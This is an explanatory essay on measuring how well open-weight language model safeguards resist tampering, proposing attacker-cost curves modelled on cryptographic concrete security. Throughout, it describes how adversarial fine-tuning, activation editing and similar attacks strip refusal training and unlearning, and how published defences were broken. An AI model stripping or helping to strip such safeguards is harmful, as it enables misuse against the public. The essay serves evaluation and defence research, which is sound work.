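# Reporting the tamper resistance of open-weight models as attacker cost curves

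## What tamper resistance is and how it is usually reported

Tamper resistance is the degree to which an AI model keeps its safeguards when someone with a copy of the model tries to remove them. The term mostly applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. While a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users can reach the model only through a service the company can monitor and shut down. Once the company publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy.

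Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs also offer little protection, because whoever runs the model can switch them off, so lasting protection has to be built into the weights.

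Developers have two main ways to add a safeguard after the model's initial training. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of declining harmful requests, and often on human preferences that favour refusals. This teaches the model not to give harmful answers, but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes an unlearning method that changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. On hazardous text, the training pushes these towards the activations of a model told that it is a novice in the subject. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values, so that the model loses as little else as possible.

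### Fine-tuning and its units

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as any modification of a model's weights or internal representations. It is usually done by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a new and much smaller set of examples. Companies fine-tune models to handle their own documents, and developers fine-tune them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance removes those refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) did this with only 51 harmful requests and compliant answers. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that the sharing site Hugging Face held about 7,000 models that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

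A real test can illustrate the terms used to describe how much fine-tuning an attacker has done. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked several models by fine-tuning them on a dataset of 9,000 harmful requests and compliant responses.

- A *step* is one update of the weights.
- The *batch size* is the number of examples that go into each update. Here it was eight.
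- An *epoch* is one pass through the whole dataset, in this case 9,000 ÷ 8 = 1,125 steps. The attack ran for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, and so used every example three times.
- The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves the weights. If it is too low the model hardly changes, and if it is too high training can wreck the model. Zloczower and colleagues ran the attack at three peak rates, the highest ten times the lowest.
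- *Full fine-tuning* updates all the weights. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, which needs much less memory. This attack used LoRA.

Steps and examples are different units, and the batch size converts one into the other. An attacker who doubles the batch size gets through the same data in half the steps. The distinction matters a good deal when comparing published claims.

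### What the tests measure

After an attack, researchers mostly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it has the hazardous knowledge needed to help with them.

For willingness a common instrument is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built because earlier tests counted almost any answer short of a refusal as a success. It consists of 313 requests that the major AI providers all prohibit, together with an automated grader. The grader is itself a language model. It records whether the response was a refusal (1) or not (0), rates how specific and how convincing the response was from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score for a response is then

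score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0 whatever else the response contains. A response that complies and earns a 4 for specificity and a 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A model's score is the average over all the requests. Souly and colleagues checked the grader against human ratings of 1,361 responses. Its scores differed from the human ones by 0.077 on average, whereas a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.484. The grader's instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, deliberately tilt its scores upward by telling it to choose the higher rating when in doubt.

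StrongREJECT scores combine willingness and competence in one number, so a model that agrees to help but produces nonsense scores close to 0. Many researchers also use the grader without the benchmark's 313 requests, so a score means little unless the reader knows which requests the model was answering. Zloczower and colleagues applied the grader to 1,000 requests from a different collection. Dombrowski and colleagues wrote their own questions on biological, chemical and cyber attacks because, they argued, existing sets lean towards common crimes.

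The standard test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice exam released by Li and colleagues. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues announced 4,157 questions, but the breakdown in *ICCU* (2026), a more recent paper on unlearning, adds up to 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To keep the questions themselves from being dangerous, domain experts wrote them about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, and removed whatever they judged too sensitive to publish. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that it could help, as Li and colleagues point out, because the model may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

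Testers usually score WMDP by checking which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, which yields an answer even from a model that would otherwise decline to answer. The result can depend heavily on format. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined an unlearned model that scored around 25% on the biology questions in the standard format. When they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its written answers, it scored above 45%, which showed that much of the knowledge was still in the model.

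A model's willingness to answer dangerous requests and its knowledge can change independently, as Dombrowski and colleagues show most plainly. They removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama-3 models, which are protected mainly by refusal training. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. After tampering, compliance reached as much as 95%. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions barely changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest both before and after. Anyone who tested these models only on WMDP would have concluded that the attack did nothing. The opposite error is also possible. Qi and colleagues found that a safeguarded model with near-chance WMDP accuracy answered harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

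Reports should give general capability alongside both scores, because a defender can most easily reach a WMDP score of 25% by ruining the model. Researchers therefore also run broad tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic and professional subjects. Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. One of the rival methods they tried did worse on both tests, leaving WMDP biology at 59.5% and MMLU at 45.2%.

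The same check applies to the attacker, who wants a model that is harmful and still works. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' attacks on a defended version of Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy on general questions dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. That is hard to count as a full success for the attacker. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues count only attacks after which the model keeps at least nine-tenths of its score on MMLU-Pro, a variant of the same exam. Even this limit can miss some damage. In the Llama-3 experiments, fine-tuning typically lowered the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal.

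### The fixed-length test

Most developers of open-weight models publish nothing on tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Developers more commonly test the finished model by prompting it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* explains that prompting gives only a lower bound on how bad a model's worst behaviour is, and doesn't cover what an attacker can do by changing the weights.

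Researchers who design defences do run such attacks. They typically fix an attack in advance (the data, the training procedure, the number of steps or examples and a range of learning rates), run it against the defended model and measure harmfulness at the end. If harmfulness has stayed low, they report that the defence "withstands" the attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced a defence called TAR, says in its abstract that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". Its conclusion calls TAR the first method robust under the authors' own red-teaming, meaning their own simulated attacks. The designers of another defence, RepNoise, reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. These results come from different tests. Hossain and colleagues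 compared four well-known defences and found that their designers had no standard evaluation in common.

A limited claim can be sound. Qi and colleagues mention the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. Nobody takes this to mean that the safe is unbreakable. But people tend to drop the limits when they repeat claims about models, so "withstands 500 steps" becomes "tamper-resistant". Even when the limit is stated, a pass does not show what happens beyond it, which is what a buyer of the safe would most like to know.

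This kind of reporting can hide a lot. Suppose two research groups each publish a defence, and both count a safeguard as defeated once the StrongREJECT score reaches 0.4. Each group runs the same 500-step attack, and general capability holds up throughout.

| Steps of the same attack | Harmfulness, defence A | Harmfulness, defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 600 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
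| 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Both groups can truthfully write that their defence withstands 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which gives a reader no reason to prefer either one. Yet defence B takes roughly 80 times as many steps to break as defence A. If each step took a second, an attacker would break A in ten minutes and B in about 14 hours. A longer pass-or-fail test wouldn't show this difference either, because both defences would fail any test long enough to break B.

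### Claimed and independently found resistance

The length of a test matters because the evidence suggests that defences generally do not last well beyond it. In a review of the field, Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When outside researchers test these defences, the best withstand several hundred steps. Ordinary refusal training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. In his 2025 talk, Casper gave a lower estimate, saying that current techniques withstand a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

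Hossain and colleagues restate this contrast entirely in steps, as is common, but the original wording compares examples with steps. This difference in units may account for some of the gap. At a batch size of 32, an attack of 300 steps uses 9,600 examples, which is well within "thousands". The units do not account for all of the gap, because TAR's designers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues recovered most of the supposedly unlearned knowledge in runs of 1,000. The direction of the gap seems well established, but its size is much harder to determine because few of the papers report enough to convert one unit into the other.

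The gap comes from an asymmetry that better testing cannot remove. As Zloczower and colleagues put it, the defender acts once, before release. The attacker then has the weights and can decide how long to train. A defender who has prepared for 1,000 steps cannot respond to an attacker who runs 2,000, because the weights are already out. Zloczower and colleagues also cite an older observation from research on attacks against machine learning systems, that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A fixed-length test in effect assumes such a situation, and it lets the defence's designer set the training length, which the attacker controls after release.

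Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make the job more laborious. Peter Henderson and colleagues described the same aim in 2023 as raising the costs of harmful use. Even against a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, Casper and colleagues note, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and nobody yet knows how much the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data would slow an attacker down.

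## How cryptographers report security as attacker cost

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key. An attacker who has a sample of the data in both scrambled and unscrambled form can try every possible key until one fits. Cryptographers can't rule out this attack, so they have long described a cipher's strength by how much work the attack takes.

Suppose an attacker can test a trillion (10^12) keys a second. DES, the American encryption standard of the late 1970s, uses a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, possible keys, and the attacker can try them all in 20 hours. Its successor, AES, can use a 128-bit key, which is 72 bits longer. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every key at the same speed would take about 10^19 years, nearly a billion times the age of the universe.

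These figures describe only one attack, and an attacker may know a better one. In the *concrete security* framework, a claim must state the attacker's resources and cover every attacker with those resources.

### Advantage

Theorists had mostly worked with another kind of claim, asymptotic security, which describes what happens as a scheme's security parameter λ (typically the key length) grows without limit. A scheme is secure in this sense if, for every constant c, any attacker whose running time grows only polynomially with λ, say as λ^2 or λ^10, has a success probability below 1/λ^c once λ is large enough. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* that this definition guarantees that some λ is large enough but gives no way to work out which. Anyone choosing a key length needs that number. The definition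 also doesn't apply to DES, because its key length is fixed.

Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (1994), in *The Security of Cipher Block Chaining*, used explicit numbers instead. They studied a standard way of computing a short tag that shows who sent a message. The method uses a block cipher, which scrambles data in blocks of fixed size. They measured how good the cipher is with a guessing game. The attacker gets a sealed box that returns an output for any input. A hidden coin flip decides whether the box contains the cipher under a random secret key or a function picked at random. The attacker sends inputs (*queries*), studies the outputs and guesses which one the box contains.

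The attacker's *advantage* is the improvement over blind guessing. An attacker who answers "cipher" 80% of the time when the box holds the cipher and 30% of the time when it holds a random function has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An attacker who ignores the outputs has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. (The 1994 paper halves these values, but later papers mostly do not.) A scheme is *(t, q, ε)-secure* if no attacker who runs for time t and makes q queries gets an advantage above ε.

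A cipher can satisfy this definition for some values of t, q and ε and fail it for others. In the full journal version, *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000) say that their framework has no fixed notion of a "secure" cipher. Instead, every cipher has an insecurity function, which gives the largest advantage any attacker can obtain for each t and q. A (t, q, ε) claim describes one point on that function, much as "withstands 500 steps" describes one point on a longer curve.

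The framework counts time and queries separately because the defender has some control over queries, for example by changing the key after a certain amount of data, but can't cap the time attackers spend computing on their own machines. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) counts five resources: running time, the number of encryption queries, the number of decryption queries, and the volume of data the attacker gets back from each kind of query. Earlier work had folded all of these into running time, since an attacker can't make more queries than it has time for. Bellare and colleagues objected that genuine samples of encrypted data are usually harder to get than computing time.

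### How security falls as queries grow

A block cipher under a fixed key never turns two different inputs into the same output, since otherwise nobody could decrypt. A random function has no such restriction, and sooner or later it repeats itself. An attacker can therefore send q different inputs, answer "random function" if any two outputs match, and answer "cipher" if none do. Among q outputs there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs. If each output is n bits long, a given pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so the chance of any match is at most

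q(q − 1) / 2^(n+1).

Bellare and colleagues prove in the journal version that no attacker can gain more than this from the cipher's failure to repeat itself, however much computing power it has. They also show that the simple attack just described achieves at least 63% of the bound for as long as the bound stays below 1, which leaves little room for a better estimate. DES works on 64-bit blocks and AES on 128-bit blocks, which gives these limits on the attacker's advantage:

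| Queries | 64-bit blocks | 128-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 3 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-27 |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 0.03 | 2 × 10^-21 |
| 2^32 (about 4 billion) | 0.5 | 3 × 10^-20 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | no guarantee | 2 × 10^-15 |
| 2^64 | no guarantee | 0.5 |

The bound grows with the square of q, so a thousand times as many queries make it a million times larger. A longer key doesn't help, because the weakness comes from the block size. 2^32 blocks of 64 bits hold about 34 gigabytes, and a careful user changes the key long before encrypting that much. Both ciphers would have looked practically perfect in a test that stopped at a million queries.

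### Bits of security

Cryptographers often compress the whole function into one number. If an attack takes time t and succeeds with probability ε, the attacker needs roughly t/ε time per success. A scheme's *bits of security* are the smallest value of log2(t/ε) over all attacks. A search through 2^128 keys succeeds within t trials with probability t/2^128, so t/ε equals 2^128 wherever the attacker stops, and key search gives AES-128 a rating of 128 bits. An attack that took 2^80 operations and worked once in 2^20 attempts would lower the rating to 100 bits.

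The unit makes very different schemes comparable. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) lists several that cryptographers conventionally rated at 128 bits, including AES with a 128-bit key, the elliptic curve P-256 with 256-bit keys, and RSA with 3,072-bit keys. RSA needs such long keys because attackers can factor a large number far faster than by trying every possible factor. The US standards agency NIST therefore sets minimum security strengths in its key management guidance, along with rules on how long to use a key. The strictest American rules, for national security systems, aim for 256 bits throughout.

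A single number is also incomplete because the bits of security a cipher provides in use depend on how much data the user encrypts before changing the key. Chen and colleagues calculate that splitting the same data among k keys adds between log2(k) and 2·log2(k) bits, so using 1,024 keys instead of one adds 10 to 20 bits.

### Proofs, reductions and known attacks

Nobody can try every possible attack, so a claim about all attackers needs some other support. Bernstein and Lange analyze a typical claim, that an attacker limited to 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 blocks of messages has at most a 2^-20 chance, about one in a million, of breaking the 1994 paper's tagging scheme when it uses AES as its cipher.

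Part of the support is an unconditional proof by Bellare and colleagues. If the scheme used an ideal random function in place of AES, an attacker's advantage would be at most 1.5 × q²m²/2^n, where q is the number of messages, m is the number of blocks in each, and n is the block length in bits. For a billion messages of 16 kilobytes with 128-bit blocks, this is less than 5.4 × 10^-15. The bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, but AES is not an ideal random function.

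A *reduction* connects the ideal case to the real one by turning any successful attack on the scheme into an attack on AES using similar resources. If AES resists, so does the scheme, apart from a small loss that the theorem states (here about 2^-27). Mossayebi and Schack (2016) illustrate such a result with concrete numbers in *Concrete Security Against Adversaries with Quantum Superposition Access to Encryption and Decryption*. If an attacker gains an advantage of 0.02 against scheme X in 10,000 seconds with a billion queries, another attacker with the same time and queries gains at least 0.01 against scheme Y.

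Reductions are not always this efficient. In one of Mossayebi and Schack's theorems, the advantage shrinks by a factor of 2(q + 1) for q queries, so after a billion queries an advantage of 0.02 becomes 10^-11. Such a weak attack on the cipher would not be surprising, so the theorem gives little assurance at that budget. An asymptotic analysis would treat both reductions as equally good.

The remaining support comes from the record of attacks on AES itself. No one has proved that AES is hard to break, but cryptanalysts have studied it for decades, and the field conjectures that no attack does dramatically better than the best one known. Under this conjecture, an attacker with this budget succeeds with probability at most 2^-21, and adding the reduction's loss still leaves the total below 2^-20. The conjecture for DES has to be weaker because it must cover two known attacks, key search and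 linear cryptanalysis. Linear cryptanalysis needs little computing but about 2^40 samples of the cipher's output.

The claim therefore rests on a conjecture, as Bellare and colleagues acknowledge. The proof and the reduction concentrate the uncertainty in AES. Cryptanalysts could never closely study all of the hundreds of schemes that use AES, but they can study AES itself.

### Attacks that exist but that nobody can find

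Bernstein and Lange noticed that the standard definition is flawed because it covers every algorithm that runs within time t, including algorithms that nobody has a feasible way of finding.

The usual attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. It follows pseudorandom paths from point to point along the curve until two of them meet, which reveals the secret key. An attacker who already has a table of about 2^86 well-chosen points can recover the key in only about 2^86 steps, by following a new path until it reaches a point in the table. Building the table takes around 2^170 steps, about four trillion times the work of the usual attack. But the definition counts only the steps needed to run the finished algorithm, so under it P-256 provides 86 bits of security instead of 128.

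Bellare and colleagues had tried to prevent such attacks by adding the length of the attacker's program to its running time, but that doesn't help here because the table is no larger than the running time. Bernstein and Lange stress that these attacks pose no actual risk to users, but they object that the definition doesn't measure what attackers can do. They recommend counting only attacks that someone could construct, and measuring cost as the area of the hardware multiplied by the time it runs. A machine that stores 2^86 points is enormous, so the table gives no benefit on this measure.

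Fine-tuning raises the same accounting question. An attack on a model may take 200 steps with settings that took weeks of trial and error to find. Assuming that an attacker can skip this search is much more realistic here than in Bernstein and Lange's examples, since one person can do it and publish the settings for everyone else.

### Restating the cost when attacks improve

Security ratings based on the best known attack have to change when someone finds a better one. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an improved attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of recovering a key for the smallest version at 2^38, down from 2^64, a reduction by a factor of 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimates for the two larger versions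 fell from 2^150 to 2^108 logic gates and from 2^288 to 2^182, though both remain impractical to attack. HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its former strength, which removed much of its appeal, and the newsletter qtonicquantum reports that the scheme was out of the competition 17 hours after publication.

Anthropic's second result concerned AES-128, which encrypts each block in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. The new attack works on the seven-round version, as earlier ones did, but runs 200 to 800 times faster. It requires 2^105 encryptions of inputs the attacker chooses, so even the seven-round version is safe in practice.

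Finding each attack cost about $100,000 in computing. In the early runs on AES, the model concluded that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then told it to look for new ideas, and it found the key idea within days. Anyone who had read only the early results would have taken them as evidence that attacks on AES could not be improved, but the model had not searched thoroughly.

A more difficult case followed in November. Several of NIST's new standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The standards use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient. An internal Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. Its running time grows far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible, roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n,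 where n is the size of each structured component.

This is a major asymptotic advance, but it reveals little about the security of any particular key. An attack that took n^(c·log2 n) operations would have the same asymptotic description whether the constant c were 1 or 16, but at n = 256 it would need 2^64 operations in the first case and 2^1024 in the second. The standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both fix n at 256 and gain strength by using more components.

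CIRG, a panel of cryptographers, estimates in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still out of reach. The panel nevertheless expects the new attack to improve, and advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise sees no need for immediate action but thinks that cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it was still confident in the standards, but called it urgent for the field to re-evaluate its projections, given what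 AI tools can now do.

Anthropic also said it had found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this negative result as meaningful support for those systems. The panel wants AI companies to publish such results routinely, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

Public records of attacks can be out of date, however. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in The Record. The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The details are secret, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought.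 If so, the 128-bit rating of P-256 is wrong, and outsiders cannot yet say what the new rating should be.

### What carries over to model safeguards

The form of a concrete-security claim also works well for open-weight models. A developer can name a type of attack, state the attacker's resources and report the outcome without declaring the model "tamper-resistant". The reasons for counting resources separately also apply. Computing power for fine-tuning is easy to buy, but good examples of harmful answers in a specialised field may be hard to get, much as encrypted samples are for a codebreaker.

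Naming the type of attack matters as much as stating the budget. The three encryption schemes in the 1997 paper by Bellare and colleagues are provably secure against attackers who can have messages of their choice encrypted, but simple attacks break all three once the attacker can also have messages decrypted. Similarly, a model that resists fine-tuning on harmful examples may fail when someone edits its internal activations, so a result for one class of attacker doesn't establish resistance to another. Developers can also group attackers by budget when deciding whether to release a model.

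Cryptographers' habit of keeping a security margin is, if anything, more important for open weights. A spy who records encrypted traffic today can wait years for a better attack, and changing the cipher later does not protect that traffic. Attackers can also wait with published weights, which nobody can recall, so a safeguard that barely withstands this year's attacks is likely to fail against next year's.

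Claims about attacker cost have much weaker support for models than for cryptography. Models have no counterpart to AES or factoring, a well-studied hard problem that an attacker would have to solve to remove a safeguard, so their security can't be proved by reduction to one. Theorists have proved some results about fine-tuning, but for deployed language models nearly all the evidence comes from the best attack tried so far, which gives an upper bound on the cost of a breach but no lower bound. The public record of attacks is also far smaller than the one for AES.

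Developers also have nothing like key length to adjust. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of searching for it and barely affects the user. Nobody knows how to double the work of fine-tuning away a safeguard with so little effect on the user.

Success is also defined differently. A codebreaker either gets the key or does not, and ε is the probability of getting it. A model can give more or less harmful help, so a claim about a safeguard needs a score instead of a probability, and a chosen threshold for what counts as a breach.

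The most basic difference between a cipher and an open-weight model is that the model contains no secret. Cryptographers assume that attackers know everything about a cipher except the key, so its security depends entirely on the key, which each user chooses afresh. Someone who downloads a model has all of it, including any hazardous knowledge that training left in the weights. An attacker who finds an AES key exposes only the data encrypted under that key. But everyone has the same open-weight model, so once one person strips its safeguards and uploads the result, other attackers only need to download it.

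## Stating a tamper-resistance claim in units of cost

A claim about tamper resistance is testable if an attacker who reads it knows what result would refute it. The claim must therefore specify the attacker's access, how harmful the model must become to count as breached, how much general capability it must keep, and the attacker's budget, including the unit.

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to it, so access here means the kinds of change the claim covers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says worst-case analysis should cover fine-tuning, steering (altering activations while the model runs), editing, pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing weights less precisely), distillation (training a second model on the outputs of the first), merging with other models and inserting backdoors. Few tests cover nearly that many, so a claim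 should list the ones the testers tried. It should also state what the attacker had besides the weights, such as a collection of harmful examples.

The *breach threshold* is a score on a named test, such as 0.4 on StrongREJECT. Testers have to choose it before the attack. Otherwise, a designer whose model scored 0.55 could set the threshold at 0.6 and report no breach.

The *capability floor* is harder to set. Zloczower and colleagues tested a defence called VAA, which trains a model to keep refusing when its weights shift slightly. On Zephyr-7B, harmfulness never rose above 0.069 in 3,375 fine-tuning steps at any of three learning rates. But the defended model's general accuracy was only 0.425 at release, against 0.664 for the undefended one. If the floor were nine-tenths of the undefended model's accuracy, or about 0.6, the defended model would already be below it at release, and no attack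 could count as a success. If the floor were nine-tenths of the defended model's own accuracy, or about 0.38, the model might well stay above it after an attack. Testers can avoid the ambiguity by stating the floor as an absolute score.

### Harmfulness and cost as functions

With these parts fixed, two functions describe the safeguard. Take all the attacks the claim covers, and discard any that leave the model below the capability floor. Then

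H(b) = the highest harmfulness that any remaining attack reaches at a cost of b or less,

C(h) = the lowest cost at which any remaining attack reaches harmfulness h or more.

If no attack ever reaches h, C(h) is infinite.

Both functions describe the same curve, with budget on the horizontal axis and harmfulness on the vertical. H(b) is the height of the curve at budget b, and C(h) is the budget at which the curve first reaches harmfulness h. H(b) is at least h exactly when C(h) is at most b, so "H(500 steps) is below 0.4" and "C(0.4) is more than 500 steps" are the same claim. In the invented example of defences A and B, if the attack shown was the best available, C(0.4) is between 500 and 600 steps for A and between 5,000 and 50,000 for B.

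H(b) can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker with more money can choose to spend less. Harmfulness can fall during a single run, as it did in the attack on Qwen3-8B, but an attacker who saved copies of the model along the way could keep the most harmful one, provided it was still above the capability floor.

Nobody can try every attack, so a measured H(b) may be too low and a measured C(h) too high. Both errors flatter the defence.

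The closest published match to C(h) comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. For a given attack, they define the *hitting time* as the smallest number of updates after which the model's expected loss on the attacker's data is at or below a chosen level. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the text it is training on. They then take the minimum over a family of attacks. They also allow a limit on lost capability, and they require any claim about compute to include the compute the attacker uses to change the weights before training starts. The main difference from C(h), which concerns harmful answers to new requests, is that a low loss on the attacker's own examples does not guarantee such answers.

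### What the downloaded weights save an attacker

An attacker downloads a model because most of the training they need has already been done. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed measuring how much of this head start a safeguard removes. They compare the released model with a *randomly initialised* one, which has the same architecture but has not been trained.

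If harmful examples are scarce, the relevant measure is the data advantage:

E_data(n) = max over f of M(f(θ, D_n)) − max over f of M(f(θ_r, D_n)).

θ stands for the released weights, θ_r for random weights and D_n for a set of n examples of the harmful task. The attacker picks the best adaptation procedure f from a fixed family, such as fine-tuning with various settings, and M scores the result. If the released model reaches 85% accuracy after 100 examples and the model with random weights reaches 60%, the data advantage at n = 100 is 25 percentage points. Henderson and colleagues average this over different values of n. A perfect safeguard brings the average to zero or below for the harmful task and leaves it high for all other tasks.

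If examples are plentiful, even a random model may learn the task eventually, and the released weights mainly save computing. The measure is then

E_compute(p) = C(F, θ_r, p) − C(F, θ, p),

where C is the compute needed to reach performance p using procedures from the family F. Henderson and colleagues suggest counting it in arithmetic operations, training steps, settings searched or elapsed time. On a plot with one curve for each starting model, E_data is the vertical gap between the curves at a given budget and E_compute is the horizontal gap at a given level of performance.

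Their experiment tested only the data advantage. They tried to prevent anyone from training BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to identify people's gender from professional biographies, while keeping it able to identify their professions. They first replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise a randomly initialized model could learn gender from ten examples, which left the pretrained model almost no advantage to lose.

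The defence, MLAC, repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps on the forbidden task. It then changes the starting weights to make the simulated attack less effective, while training on the permitted task to keep the model useful. After 50,000 rounds, Henderson and colleagues attacked the resulting model. Each attacker had 50 trials to search over learning rate, batch size, number of steps (up to 1,000) and which layers to leave unchanged. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and examples. They also let the attacker tune its settings on the full evaluation set, which is more help than a real attacker with few examples would have.

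The defended model learned gender about as poorly as a random one at every dataset size. An older method that tries to erase gender information without simulating an attack made no visible difference. Simulating attacks of only 16 steps protected against attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

This is a stronger test than many later ones because it counts the attacker's search and clearly defines success. But it covers one classification task on a tiny model, and the result may not hold for large models. TAR, which Qi and colleagues broke, also trains against simulated attacks.

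### The lowest and highest possible cost

Henderson and colleagues' stated goal is that an adversary "would rather start from scratch" than use the released model. No safeguard can do better than this. An attacker can always overwrite the downloaded weights with random numbers, at practically no cost, and train a new model. So for any level of harmfulness,

C_defended(h) ≤ C_scratch(h).

E_compute can still be negative if the family F contains only ordinary fine-tuning, because a safeguard might make the weights a worse starting point than random ones. A sensible attacker would then discard the weights or reset only the parts that get in the way, as Henderson and colleagues also expect.

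The real ceiling is often much lower, because the attacker may be able to start from somebody else's model. Henderson and colleagues point out that if access to one model is restricted, malicious users can switch to an equally capable one that is openly available. A safeguard on one model therefore can't raise the attacker's cost above that of using the cheapest suitable alternative.

The *undefended reference*, at the other end, is the same model without the safeguard under test. Testers attack it in the same way to measure how much the safeguard adds to the attacker's cost. After three epochs at the highest learning rate, Zloczower and colleagues' six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527. The undefended model scored 0.528, so by that point the defences made almost no difference. Testers can also use the reference to identify weak attacks. If an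 attack fails on the undefended model too, its failure on the defended one is no evidence that the defence works.

The *cost multiplier* is the defended model's breach cost divided by the undefended model's. It is undefined if the undefended model starts above the threshold, because its breach cost is then zero. In that case testers can report the difference in cost, as Henderson and colleagues do.

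### Why steps are a poor unit

Published claims most often state cost in training steps, which are among the least informative units. The batch size sets how much data each step uses, so an attacker can get past a limit stated in steps by using bigger batches.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), which describes models whose developers filtered hazardous material out of the initial training data, reports resistance to "10,000 steps and 300M tokens" of adversarial fine-tuning. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Because the claim includes both units, readers can work out that each step used about 30,000 tokens. Zloczower and colleagues' attack used at most 4,096 tokens per step, so its 3,375 steps were about a third of the number in *Deep Ignorance* but used less than a twentieth of the tokens.

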